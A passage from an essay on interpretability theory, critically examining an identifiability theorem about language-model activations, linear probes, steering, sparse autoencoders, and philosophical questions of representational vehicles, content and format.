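Suppose a plural subject makes "are" a thousand times as likely as "is", and a singular subject does the reverse. After a text whose subject is clearly plural, the difference for a singular configuration is about −13.8, and making the plural even more certain doesn't bring it closer to zero. δ can be near zero only if the odds between the two tokens hardly depend on the configuration, in which case they hardly depend on the text either. If that held for all the tokens used in L, the network would have almost the same activation after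 every text. Liu and colleagues limit the condition in their explanation to configurations relevant to the text and the two tokens, which is more plausible, but their proof sums over every configuration that is possible given y₀. The equation with the remainder follows from an exact fit and diversity, but this argument doesn't justify dropping the remainder. *Concept Component Analysis* replaces the coverage condition with a requirement that the text almost completely determine the concepts, along with a similar limit on total variation.

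Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions on real models. They trained 27 linear probes, scaled the probes' outputs to sum to one, and used the results as a proxy for the probabilities of the configurations. The largest estimated TV was 0.294, and the product TV · |log ε| never exceeded 0.086, which they take as evidence that the remainder is negligible. But they used 0.747 for ε, and the theorem needs ε near zero. The product was small largely because the logarithm of 0.747 is close to zero. With ε at 0.001 and TV at 0.294, the product would be about 2.

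### Directions, steering and probes

If the approximation holds, it would explain three familiar findings about linear structure. Take two texts that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, and suppose that each text nearly settles its whole configuration. The probability of a configuration is then roughly the probability of its number value times the probability of everything else. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the part for everything else cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other:

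h(x₁) − h(x₀) ≈ Aₖ [log p(cₖ | x₁) − log p(cₖ | x₀)]

Here cₖ is the concept of number, and Aₖ adds up the columns of A that belong to the same value of cₖ. For a concept with two values, the right side is always a multiple of one fixed vector, so the difference between "album" and "albums" should be roughly parallel to the difference between any other singular and its plural, just as "man" minus "woman" is roughly parallel to "king" minus "queen".

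The same vector accounts for steering, in which a researcher adds a concept's direction to an activation to change the output. According to the corollary, adding the vector has the same effect as changing the log-probabilities of that concept's values without changing the other concepts. The corollary covers only the final activation, but researchers often steer at earlier layers, where quite different vectors can have the same effect.

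Liu and colleagues derive that a linear classifier, or probe, can separate texts that differ only in cₖ, and that its weights W satisfy W Aₖ ≈ I, where I is the identity matrix. For a two-valued concept, this requires only that the dot product of the probe's weights and the concept's direction be about 1, on a suitable scale. This single equation constrains hundreds or thousands of weights, so it leaves the probe's direction largely undetermined.

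### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the theorem in simulations, where they knew the latent concepts. They connected binary latent variables in random graphs, generated binary observations from them, and trained a small network to predict one hidden observation from the others. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the latent variables from the network's features. With three latent variables, the classifier's accuracy rose as the network got more observations, and so more information about the latent variables. In further simulations, with four to eight latent variables and graphs of three densities, accuracy stayed high throughout. These results fit the theory, though the simulations don't meet the theorem's conditions. The hidden observation has two possible values, and the diversity condition would require 257 for a layer of 256 units.

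Nobody knows the latent variables for real language models, so Liu and colleagues tested the corollary about probes instead. They used 27 two-valued concepts that Park and colleagues had compiled as lists of word pairs, ranging from four pairs for pronouns and their possessives ("he", "his") to 228 for German and Spanish words. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the activations of the paired words and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sides. They then scaled all the vectors to the same length and took the dot product of each concept's direction with each classifier's weights. In the resulting table, the diagonal entries compare each concept's direction with its own classifier, and the other entries compare it with other concepts' classifiers. In Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the table was close to the identity matrix, with high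 values on the diagonal and low ones elsewhere.

This test is weaker than it looks because the directions and the classifiers came from the same pairs. A classifier that correctly separates plurals from singulars gives plurals a higher average score, so its weights must have a positive dot product with the average difference between the two. By Cover's count, a linear classifier on 4,096 numbers can separate the words in even 228 pairs under any labeling, unless the points happen to be specially arranged. Pairs of random words would therefore also produce a positive diagonal, though perhaps with lower values. The low values off the diagonal are also unsurprising, since two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

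Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the test, using half of each concept's pairs for the direction and the other half for the classifier. The diagonal still stood out, unlike in a control with shuffled labels. This result held for several random splits and for eight new lists, such as positive and negative words, so the alignment isn't just an effect of using the same words twice. But both halves still come from one list, and if its plurals are mostly words like "albums", a direction for a final "s" could pass. Some lists also don't fit the assumption that only one concept changes very well. For example, "ant" is paired with "black" as a thing and its colour, and "bus" with "seats" as a thing and its part. The test also doesn't use the probabilities of latent concepts, and any theory on which a concept shifts activations in a consistent direction predicts the same table.

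Liu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large stock, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. They trained four kinds, with 32,768 features each, on the final activations of three Pythia models. For each of the 27 concepts, they looked for the feature that correlated best with a linear probe's output. The average correlations were between 0.69 and 0.75 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and between 0.70 and 0.77 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. A new variant of their own design did best in both.

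They conclude that sparsity alone may not be enough to separate the concepts. But they used a probe as the reference, so the scores measure agreement with the probe, not with a known latent variable. High scores are also easy to get when there are few pairs to match. In the larger model, the new variant reached 0.995 for pronouns and possessives, with only four pairs and 32,768 features to choose from. It reached 0.506 for things and their parts, with fifty pairs.

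### What the theorems take a concept to be

*Concept Component Analysis* gives the most explicit definition of a concept in this approach. It defines a concept as a discrete latent variable whose values each correspond to a distinct attribute that people can interpret, such as a tense or a sentiment. The proofs rely on the discreteness and the assumed process that generates the text, but not on people being able to interpret the values, so they apply equally to any latent variables that fit the equation.

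*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran et al., 2024) defines a concept by a linear map on a continuous latent space, built from a set of "atomic" concept vectors. The points where a concept has a given value form an affine subspace, a flat slice of the space that need not pass through the origin. The theorem shows that the values of the atomic concepts can be recovered up to scaling and shifting, but it doesn't cover recovery of the rest of the latent space.

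Marconato and colleagues define a linear property without latent variables, as a relation between a text and a question added to it. A network has the property for "Is the text written in English?" if a linear probe on its representation of the text alone gives the same probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the network does when given the text followed by the question. Marconato and colleagues note that such properties could in principle also hold for meaningless strings of characters, and suggest that when they hold for meaningful strings, the likely reason is a regularity in how people write.

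*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept still more broadly, as any function that assigns each input a probability distribution over a set of values. Both plural number and Hewitt and Liang's random tags are concepts under this definition.

In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concepts as latent random variables that generate the network's activations rather than its text. They show with a small example that the activations alone may not determine the concepts. Suppose there are only two possible activations, u and v, and each occurs half the time. One explanation has a concept value a, which occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three, and a value b, which always produces v. Another has two equally common values, c, which always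 produces u, and d, which always produces v. Both explanations give u and v the correct frequencies. But when v occurs, a and b are equally likely under the first explanation, while d is certain under the second. A unique answer requires restrictions on which explanations are allowed, and their main theorem gives a way to check whether a given set of restrictions is enough.

### When the fit is only close

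The theorem about two networks assumes that their probabilities are identical, and Liu and colleagues assume that the network has learned the true distribution exactly. Neither assumption holds for real networks. Marconato and colleagues point out that a softmax gives every string some probability, while some strings never occur in real text, and that activations of a fixed size may be too small to express the true distribution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a close fit isn't enough either. They construct pairs of networks whose probabilities are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that training reduces, although no linear map relates their activations. In one series, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while a measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for a perfect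 match, never rose above 0.001. This is possible because the theorem's proof relies on the log-probabilities of all the tokens in L, including very unlikely ones, and large errors in those barely affect the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) show that closeness in the scores before the softmax does guarantee similar activations. But a small divergence guarantees close scores only if no token's probability is too low, and for a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens the bound multiplies the divergence by at least 23 million. They also trained "student" networks to copy a "teacher" that classified images of birds and linearly encoded 33 attributes, such as crest colour. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on their activations identified the attributes barely better than chance. When students matched the teacher's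 scores instead, the best of them came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on the attributes. These were small image classifiers, and in the 2025 paper's simulations wider networks learned more similar activations, so large language models may do better than the worst case, though the theorems don't guarantee it.

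## Whether an identifiability theorem can show that the network has the concept

According to the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the final activation of a network that predicts text well is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts behind the text. The theorem is a stronger reason than a probe score to infer that the network has those concepts, because it seems to remove the main objection to probing, that the network may never use what a probe decodes.

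### The case for yes

A probe on a middle layer can find a direction that no later layer reads. The theorem concerns the vector that the unembedding reads, and under the diversity condition the unembedding reads all of it. Solving the d equations for the token differences gives

h(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ [ln P(y_j | x) − ln P(y₀ | x)]

where the bracket is a column with one entry for each of the d tokens. Two texts with the same next-token probabilities therefore have the same final activation. If a property of the text makes no difference to those probabilities, the activation can carry no information about it beyond what it shares with properties that do. Training rewards only prediction, so the obvious explanation for whatever the activation encodes is that it helps to predict. A network with an estimate of how likely a plural subject is, in a state that controls the verb and contains nothing idle,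 looks much closer to having the concept than a network in which a probe merely succeeded.

The formula for A is mostly consistent with this. The entry of D for token y_j and configuration c is p(c | y_j) − p(c | y₀). Adding up the entries for all configurations with a plural subject gives p(plural | y_j) − p(plural | y₀). A concept's direction in A is therefore zero if each of its values has the same probability given every token y_j as it has given y₀.

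But a token can be evidence for a concept that has no effect on it. Suppose that half of all subjects are plural, that 90% of plural subjects and 10% of singular ones end in "s", and that "are" follows only plurals and "is" only singulars. Once grammatical number is fixed, spelling makes no difference to any token. The entries for "are" against "is" are then 0.9 for plurals with a final "s", 0.1 for plurals without one, −0.1 for singulars with one and −0.9 for singulars without one. They add up to 1 for plural subjects and to 0.8 for subjects with a final "s". Spelling's direction in A is the same as grammatical number's, at 0.8 of the length. In general, if configurations differ only in a concept that has no effect on the tokens, their columns are parallel, so that concept gets no direction of its own.

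The approximate formula still treats "The keys" and "The children" differently. If the correct configuration has a log-probability of 0 and the others have −10, the formula puts the log-odds of "are" over "is" 8 points higher after "The keys", although we assumed the log-odds are the same after both. In the exact equation, the remainder r(x) cancels this difference. The theorem's main result drops the remainder, so its formula again depends on an idle concept. The case for yes is therefore stronger if it starts from the equation for h(x) above, which doesn't mention concepts.

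### Where the concepts come from

The theorem introduces concepts by assuming that a configuration c generated both the text and the next token. In the product A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹D, (Lᵀ)⁻¹ comes from the network and D comes from the assumed source of the text. Someone who knew that source could write down D without training a network.

Almost any variable can serve as c if the text and the next token are independent given c. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that one of two observed variables can always play this role. Here c could be the whole text, because x would then tell us nothing more about the next token. Each "concept configuration" would be a single text. The formula excludes this choice only because it would produce logarithms of zero.

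Liu and colleagues reply that people form a highly compressed model of the world, that their writing reflects this model, and that language models learn the human model rather than the world itself. If so, the latent concepts are the ones the writers had. This is a plausible reason to put human concepts into the equation, but it is a claim about writers, and the proof would hold for any other variables that fit. It also doesn't follow that whatever carries traces of a concept has the concept. The traces may just be good evidence about the writers, as tree rings are about past rainfall.

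### Rival theorists

A second theorist can describe the same text with different concepts and prove the same theorem about the same network. Suppose the first theorist uses two concepts, whether the subject is plural and whether the clause is in the past tense. The second keeps the plural concept but replaces past tense with "exactly one", which applies when the subject is plural or the clause is in the past tense, but not both. Both pairs distinguish the same four configurations, so the second theorist has only renamed them. Every number in the theorem stays the same, including D, A, the remainder, and the quantities in the total-variation and coverage conditions. If the theorem shows that the network has the concept of past tense, it also shows that the network has the concept of "exactly one".

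Two yes-or-no concepts can describe four configurations in three ways, ignoring the order of the concepts and which value counts as "yes". Three concepts can describe eight configurations in 840 ways. *SJEPA* (2026) proves a general version of this for networks that predict one internal state from another. Any invertible recoding of the states leaves the predictions unchanged if the predictor changes to match.

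Rival explanations can also differ in the configurations themselves. Squires and Ravikumar give an example with two activations and two explanations, and describe the difference as a trade-off in which one explanation puts more of the randomness into a noisy link between concept and activation, and the other puts more into the concept. They also report that the same sparse autoencoder can extract very different concepts when trained on the same data from different random starting points.

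### The wrong layer

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the last layer. Earlier experiments often found linear concepts in middle layers, and sometimes the linear structure weakened or changed before the output.

The proof doesn't extend to those layers because different activations there can produce the same outputs. If we scrambled the activations after the fourth layer of Pythia-70M with any invertible function g, and the later layers began by undoing g, every output would stay the same, but a linear probe for number might fail. The last two layers of a real transformer couldn't undo an arbitrary g, and training may favour convenient formats, but the theorem doesn't use any facts about architecture or training.

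The last layer may be a bad place to look for a concept. After "The keys to the", the next token is probably a noun such as "cabinet", whether there was one key or several. If the number of keys had no effect on the next token's probabilities, the last-layer activation at "the" couldn't encode it. But the network needs the number at the next step to predict the verb, and can get this information from middle-layer activations at "keys".

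### Two concepts and seven splits

Even at the last layer, the unembedding may read a vector without reading everything a probe can decode from it. The concepts plural and past again give four combinations, listed here in the order both, plural only, past only, neither. Suppose each text makes clear which combination applies, so that the true one has a log-probability of about 0 and the other three have −10. A probe for plural can weight the four log-probabilities by (½, ½, −½, −½), a probe for past by (½, −½, ½, −½), and a probe for "exactly one" by (−½, ½, ½, −½). If both concepts apply, the "exactly one" probe's score is 0 − 5 − 5 + 5 = −5.

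| True combination | Plural | Past | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| plural only | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| past only | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| neither | −5 | −5 | −5 |

All three probes separate their cases by the same margin. There are seven ways to split four combinations into two groups: the three in the table, and four that set one combination apart from the rest. Linear probes on the activation can make all seven splits exactly when the rank of A, the number of independent directions among its columns, is 3. The rank can't be higher, because the probabilities of the configurations add up to 1 given either token, so each row of D sums to zero, and therefore so do the four columns of A. At rank 3, the activations for the four combinations are the corners of a triangular pyramid, and a flat surface can separate any corner or pair of corners from the rest. At rank 2 they lie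 in a plane, and by Cover's count at least one split fails. At rank 1 they lie on a line, and at most three splits succeed.

The example also depends on giving the three wrong combinations equal log-probabilities. If the text provides separate evidence about number and tense, the probabilities multiply, and the combination that is wrong about both has a log-probability of −20. The score for "exactly one" is then 0 in all four cases, and no other linear probe can decode it. The probes for plural and past still work, with scores of ±10. Liu and colleagues derive this product form as an approximation for texts that nearly settle the configuration. But they prove only that a Kullback–Leibler divergence is small, and this divergence barely depends on very unlikely combinations, so the doubly wrong one could still have a log-probability of −10. In English, an ending such as "-s" and a word such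 as "yesterday" are fairly separate clues, but a reason to suspect that the whole sentence is garbled would weaken both. The product form therefore probably holds only roughly, and any departure from it makes "exactly one" decodable again, though by a smaller margin. For example, if the doubly wrong combination has −18 instead of −20, the scores are ±1.

### What the token vectors read

The verb "be" has a form for each combination: "were" for both, "are" for plural only, "was" for past only and "is" for neither. Two probes on the final activation could compute

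plural: ½ [ln P(were) + ln P(are) − ln P(was) − ln P(is)]

exactly one: ½ [ln P(are) + ln P(was) − ln P(were) − ln P(is)]

If the correct form has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, each sum is about +2.3 when its concept applies and −2.3 when it doesn't. The unembedding computes a score for each of the four verbs, but it doesn't compute either sum. A theorist does that by combining the scores, for the human concept and the contrived one alike.

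The same is true of every linear probe on the final activation. Under the diversity condition, any probe direction θ is a weighted sum of token differences, with some weights α_j, so that

θ · h(x) = Σ α_j ln [P(y_j | x) / P(y₀ | x)]

Someone could compute this number from the network's output probabilities alone. Linear decodability at the last layer is therefore a fact about the network's behaviour, and the activation adds no further information. Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for the token vectors. Under diversity, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when, after every text, the log-odds within one pair are the same multiple of the log-odds within the other.

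The vocabulary also determines which splits can affect the output. "Exactly one" has a direction in A only if some token makes it more or less likely than y₀ does. It has a direction with the verbs "are", "was", "were" and "is", because the first two imply it and the last two rule it out.

In a hypothetical language whose only possible next tokens are "walk", "walks" and "walked", "Yesterday the dog" and "Yesterday the dogs" both lead to "walked", so if the probabilities are the same, the final activations are too. The four combinations of tense and number then produce only three different activations. A linear probe can separate past from present, present plural from the rest, and present singular from the rest, but it can't separate plural subjects from singular ones. A network could predict this language perfectly with no trace of the subject's number in its final activation after a text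 about yesterday. Adding "was" and "were" to the vocabulary would make number decodable again. What the last layer has to encode therefore depends on which distinctions affect the next token, and these may not match the concepts a researcher has named.

### Natural concepts and good explanations

Defenders of the inference can reply that "exactly one of plural and past" is contrived, and that pressure to predict favours natural concepts. Wentworth and Lorell make this idea precise. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain those parts with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must account for everything the two parts share, so that the parts are independent given the latent. The first agent wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of the second agent's, whichever latent the second agent uses.

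She has this guarantee exactly when each part alone determines her latent. The condition is sufficient because any latent that connects the two parts must contain whatever each part reveals on its own. It is necessary because the second agent might use one of the two parts as his latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it connects the parts and each part alone determines it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is roughly natural, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and distant chunks have little else in common. The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone with no prior idea of a coin's bias flips it in two batches of 1,000. Either batch usually shows whether heads or tails is more common, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

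This test can favour plural over "exactly one". In "these keys", "these" and the ending of "keys" both reveal number but not tense. Number is therefore roughly natural between them, and "exactly one" isn't, since neither word determines it. But the result depends on which two parts we compare. If both parts reveal number and tense and share nothing else, the pair plural and past is natural, but so is the pair plural and "exactly one", since each pair determines the other. If the two parts are a text and its next token, the token alone would have to determine the concept. The token "are" determines number, but "the" doesn't.

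Wentworth and Lorell prove that one agent can translate another's latent, but not that a trained network will represent that latent as a separate state. They suggest only that systems with limited bandwidth will often tend to represent natural latents. This hypothesis is reasonable, but only experiments on networks can confirm it.

Defenders can also reply that the right latent model is the one that best explains the text. Suppose that the chance of seeing "yesterday" depends only on tense. Describing this with the concepts plural and past takes two probabilities, one for each tense. Describing it with plural and "exactly one" takes four, because only the two concepts together determine the tense. The first description is shorter, and brevity is a plausible test of whether concepts are natural. *SJEPA* notes that equivalent codings can differ in description length, but warns that choosing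 between them by length doesn't guarantee physically meaningful variables.

This reply does show that the choice of concepts isn't arbitrary. Plural and past are better concepts for describing English than plural and "exactly one". But they could be the best concepts for describing English even if the network's last step were best described as a list of verb scores.

### Stating the claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that researchers state three things with any claim about a network's internals. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes to the network that the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods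 behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their methods supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes", though Joshi and colleagues allow that some of this wording may be convention.

In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the estimand is the set of log-probabilities of the configurations given the text, under the assumed source. The equivalence class contains every network whose final activation differs by an invertible linear map, and every renaming of the configurations. Joshi and colleagues note that which equivalence class is acceptable depends on the task. Two-way classification only requires knowing the representation up to a linear map and a shift, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires knowing each element separately. Showing that the network has the concept of plural, rather than some recoding of it, also requires identifying each element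 separately, which the theorem doesn't do.

An identifiability theorem does support a claim about extraction. If the assumed source is correct, the network fits it exactly and the remainder is negligible, a theorist could extract any combination of the log-probabilities that A preserves. The exact fit is an idealisation. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* (Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, 2024) points out that separately trained models rarely assign equal likelihoods.

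The softmax formula also supports a limited claim about how the network uses a direction. Adding a vector v to the final activation changes the log-odds of token a over token b by exactly (u_a − u_b) · v. If v is the direction for plural, we can calculate how much adding it raises the log-odds of "are" over "is". But this calculation covers only the network's last step, and it works equally well for "exactly one" or any other direction. It doesn't show that the earlier layers computed plural number as such.

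Joshi and colleagues would accept that some questions about rival descriptions stay open until someone finds a test that separates the descriptions. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Their proposal shows which test a claim still needs. It can't do this for the claim that a network has a concept until someone specifies what would make that claim true, because without that there is no estimand.

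## Telling the carrier of a concept from what it stands for

If a network has the concept of plural number, something in it must carry the concept and stand for plural number. Philosophers call the carrier the vehicle and what it stands for the content. The two can have different properties. The word "red" has three letters and is usually printed in black, and neither is true of the colour red. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

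In Pythia-70M, the vehicle might be a direction in the activation at "cabinet", and the content might be that the subject is plural. Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues in which weights connect features to one another, so the features must be inside the network. The 2020 paper also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", and these must be in the picture. A report that a network "has a plural feature" can therefore mean that the network contains a certain direction, or that it has a state that stands for plural number.

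### Linear vehicles and their contents

A linear probe can distinguish plural from singular subjects when a flat surface separates the network's activations for the two. Its success shows how the vehicles, here the activations, are arranged. It doesn't show that they have any content, meaning that they stand for anything, or that this content also has a linear structure. For example, a researcher can double the vector for plural, although no subject is twice as plural as another.

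Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep what they have read in a single vector, to copy or reverse sequences of six numerals. To illustrate their result with three numerals, the final vector for 2 1 7, minus the one for 3 1 0, plus the one for 3 5 0, is close to the vector for 2 5 7. In such tests, the correct sequence's vector was the closest 99.2% of the time. So replacing a 1 with a 5 in a given position always shifts the vector by about the same amount. But the numerals are arbitrary symbols in both tasks. Neither task depends on 5 being four more than 1, so the constant shift gives no reason to think that the network represents the number four.

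A content can also have structure that seems to be missing from the vehicle. If the network simply added up one vector per numeral, 2 1 7 and 7 1 2 would have the same sum. Zhang and McCoy fitted the networks' vectors with a different sum:

h ≈ W · vec(f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₁ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third) + b

Here f is a vector for a numeral and r is a vector for its position. The product ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, vec lists the results in a column, and W and b are fitted constants. Multiplying each numeral's vector by its position's vector preserves the order of the numerals, which would be lost if the numeral vectors were simply added. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the networks' own vectors with ones built from this formula, the outputs were still correct 99.97% of the time. For sentences like "The actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object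 as the positions, the formula captured over 60% of the variation in three large language models' activations at the final period.

Philosophers of mind had already argued about whether a thought's content must share a structure with its vehicle, the thing that carries the content. Someone who can think that the actor sees the chef can also think that the chef sees the actor, so the contents of thoughts have parts that recombine. According to Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, classicists explain this by holding that the vehicles have matching parts, like the words of a sentence. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, allow that vehicles without such parts might produce the same abilities.

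### Neurons as vehicles

A probe that decodes plural number at "cabinet" doesn't settle what the vehicle is. The most concrete candidate is a single neuron, which here means a hidden unit in the sublayer that works on each position separately. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, each neuron computes one number a and adds that multiple of a fixed vector w to the activation. The sublayer's whole contribution is

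m = Σ aᵢ wᵢ

The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so neurons are units of its own computation, whereas someone studying the network has to search for a direction.

For years most interpretability researchers thought that neurons were poor carriers of concepts, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Recent evidence is much more favourable to neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures grew out of a single job. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it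 yourself". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how weak a response one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the activation as well as what makes them fire. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes "John" in two contexts with little else in common, when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, which makes the neuron a tidier carrier of concepts. The "John" example also shows that someone who infers what a neuron stands for from its inputs may reach a different answer from someone who infers it from its output.

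Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron values in the selectable parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features.

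A single neuron may still be too small to carry a whole concept. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token when their loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number grew about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A single neuron could carry a narrow concept very well, such as plural nouns for people, while plural number in general needs a group of neurons.

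If neurons are the vehicles, an ordinary probe result gives only indirect evidence about them. The activation at "cabinet" is the sum of the starting vector and everything that neurons and attention have added to it. A probe can decode grammatical number from this sum without showing whether one neuron supplied the information or five hundred did.

### Larger and more abstract vehicles

A direction can combine the contributions of many neurons. Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suspect networks encode features across several neurons at once, for example as almost perpendicular directions. One reason to treat a direction as the carrier of a concept is that later units can read it in a single step. If the carrier is a direction, how far the activation lies along it varies from text to text, and a probe's weights estimate, perhaps poorly, where it points.

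A region of activation space is a looser choice. All the activations on the plural side of the probe's surface would then count as the same vehicle, however much they differed in other ways. Regions suit cases like the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, since seven clusters on a ring don't need seven directions. The probe's flat surface would be the region's boundary, but it extends forever through parts of the space that no activation reaches, so it means little except near the activations the researcher tested. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) goes further. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, it holds that vehicles can be quite abstract and are generally neither neurons nor sets of neurons. In some cases it identifies them with operations the network performs.

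Harding's criteria for representation in language models treat the vehicle, or carrier, of a representation as a pattern over many inputs. In the notation quoted in *Representation in large language models*, the vehicle is h(D), the activations that a network computes over the inputs D of a task. This suits probing, because information is a statistical relation and a single activation can't correlate with anything. It also makes clear that a probe result applies only to phrases like those in D, since a new set of phrases gives a new vehicle. But it makes individual mistakes harder to explain. If the model writes "is" after a particular text with a plural subject, we want to know whether its state on that occasion was wrong, but the vehicle is a pattern over thousands of texts. A defender of the criteria has to treat each activation as an instance of the pattern and explain how it inherits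 the pattern's content.

Weights could also carry a concept, but unlike activations, they stay the same from text to text. They could store the fact that "scissors" takes a plural verb, while only an activation could carry the information that the subject of a particular sentence is plural. A probe on activations gives only indirect evidence about the weights. Distances between activations could also carry a concept, and a probe that reads one activation at a time doesn't measure them.

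Cammarata regards a network's neurons as the right units for studying it. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one true way to divide up a network. They draw a comparison with biology, where explanations of the same animal can legitimately use organs, cells or molecules. If they are right, neurons and directions could both be valid units, though a claim about representation still has to specify which it concerns.

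### Formats and the operations that exploit them

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. A format is the way a set of vehicles encodes its contents. Roman and Arabic numerals, for example, stand for the same numbers, but the usual method of column addition works only with Arabic ones. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, define a format by which computational transformations its vehicles can undergo. On their definition, a successful linear probe isn't enough to establish a state's format, because the format depends on the network's own operations and the probe is an operation the researcher applies from outside.

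Mallory distinguishes three cases. In a purely nominal format, relations between vehicles mean nothing. Some tokenisers, for instance, number tokens arbitrarily, so token 501 need not resemble token 500. In an analogue format, the vehicles mirror some structure in the world, as when a taller column of mercury stands for a higher temperature. Structural representation requires more than mirroring, because a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation uses the relation between the vehicles.

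An attention head, one of the units that make up an attention sublayer, has such an operation. For two positions i and j it computes, apart from a constant factor,

score(i, j) = (Q hᵢ) · (K hⱼ)

where Q and K are matrices of learned weights. The head turns the scores into proportions and uses them to decide how much information to bring from each earlier position. If i is "cabinet" and j is "keys", the relation between those two activations directly affects what arrives at "cabinet". Mallory concludes that such distances can carry content in addition to the directions within each activation.

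A basic recurrent network has nothing similar. It updates its single state s with each new token vector x:

s_new = g(A s_old + B x)

A and B are fixed weights, and g is a simple function that the network applies to each coordinate. The vectors for "keys" and "cabinet" may be near each other or far apart, but no step computes their dot product. Mallory therefore thinks that attention gives access to content that stays implicit in a recurrent network. The difference is probably one of degree, because a large enough recurrent network could learn to approximate the comparison that is built into attention. Some common types of recurrent network also multiply parts of their state by numbers computed from the state and the new token.

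Even in a transformer, the distances a researcher measures may not be the ones an attention head uses. Suppose activations had two coordinates and Q and K read only the first. The activations (1, 0) and (1, 5) are far apart, but the head would compute the same attention scores for both. Researchers also often compare activations from separate texts, which no attention head receives together.

### Maley's objection

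In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (2026), Maley rejects the distinction between analogue and structural formats. A thermometer has one magnitude that rises with temperature. Maley extends this to several dimensions with a greyscale photograph, where positions on the paper mirror positions in the scene and the grey level at each point mirrors the brightness there. The same account covers maps, the standard example of structural representation, so Maley sees no separate kind of representation to explain.

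The paper also argues against defining the mirroring as an isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing that preserves relations. A thermometer whose liquid rises from 0 to 100 centimetres in one-centimetre steps has only 101 possible heights, but there are infinitely many temperatures between 0 and 100 degrees. Maley requires only a homomorphism, which preserves the order but can assign the same height to many temperatures.

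Mallory had used partial isomorphism, which pairs off only some of the elements, but now concedes that homomorphism is better because it allows for redundancy, where two different vehicles stand for the same thing. A mapping for networks has to be tolerant in two ways, because many different sentences can share a value along the plural direction, and many different activations can carry the information that a subject is plural.

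Mallory keeps the distinction itself. An analogue format can be useful even if nothing computes with the relations, because a little noise in the vehicle causes only a little error in the content. Shea makes a related point about neurons whose firing rate represents the number of items. Similar rates represent similar numbers, which helps with computations such as addition, but Shea still distinguishes this organisation from structural representation. Mallory argues that adding dimensions to the medium wouldn't change that, because it wouldn't add any operations that exploit them.

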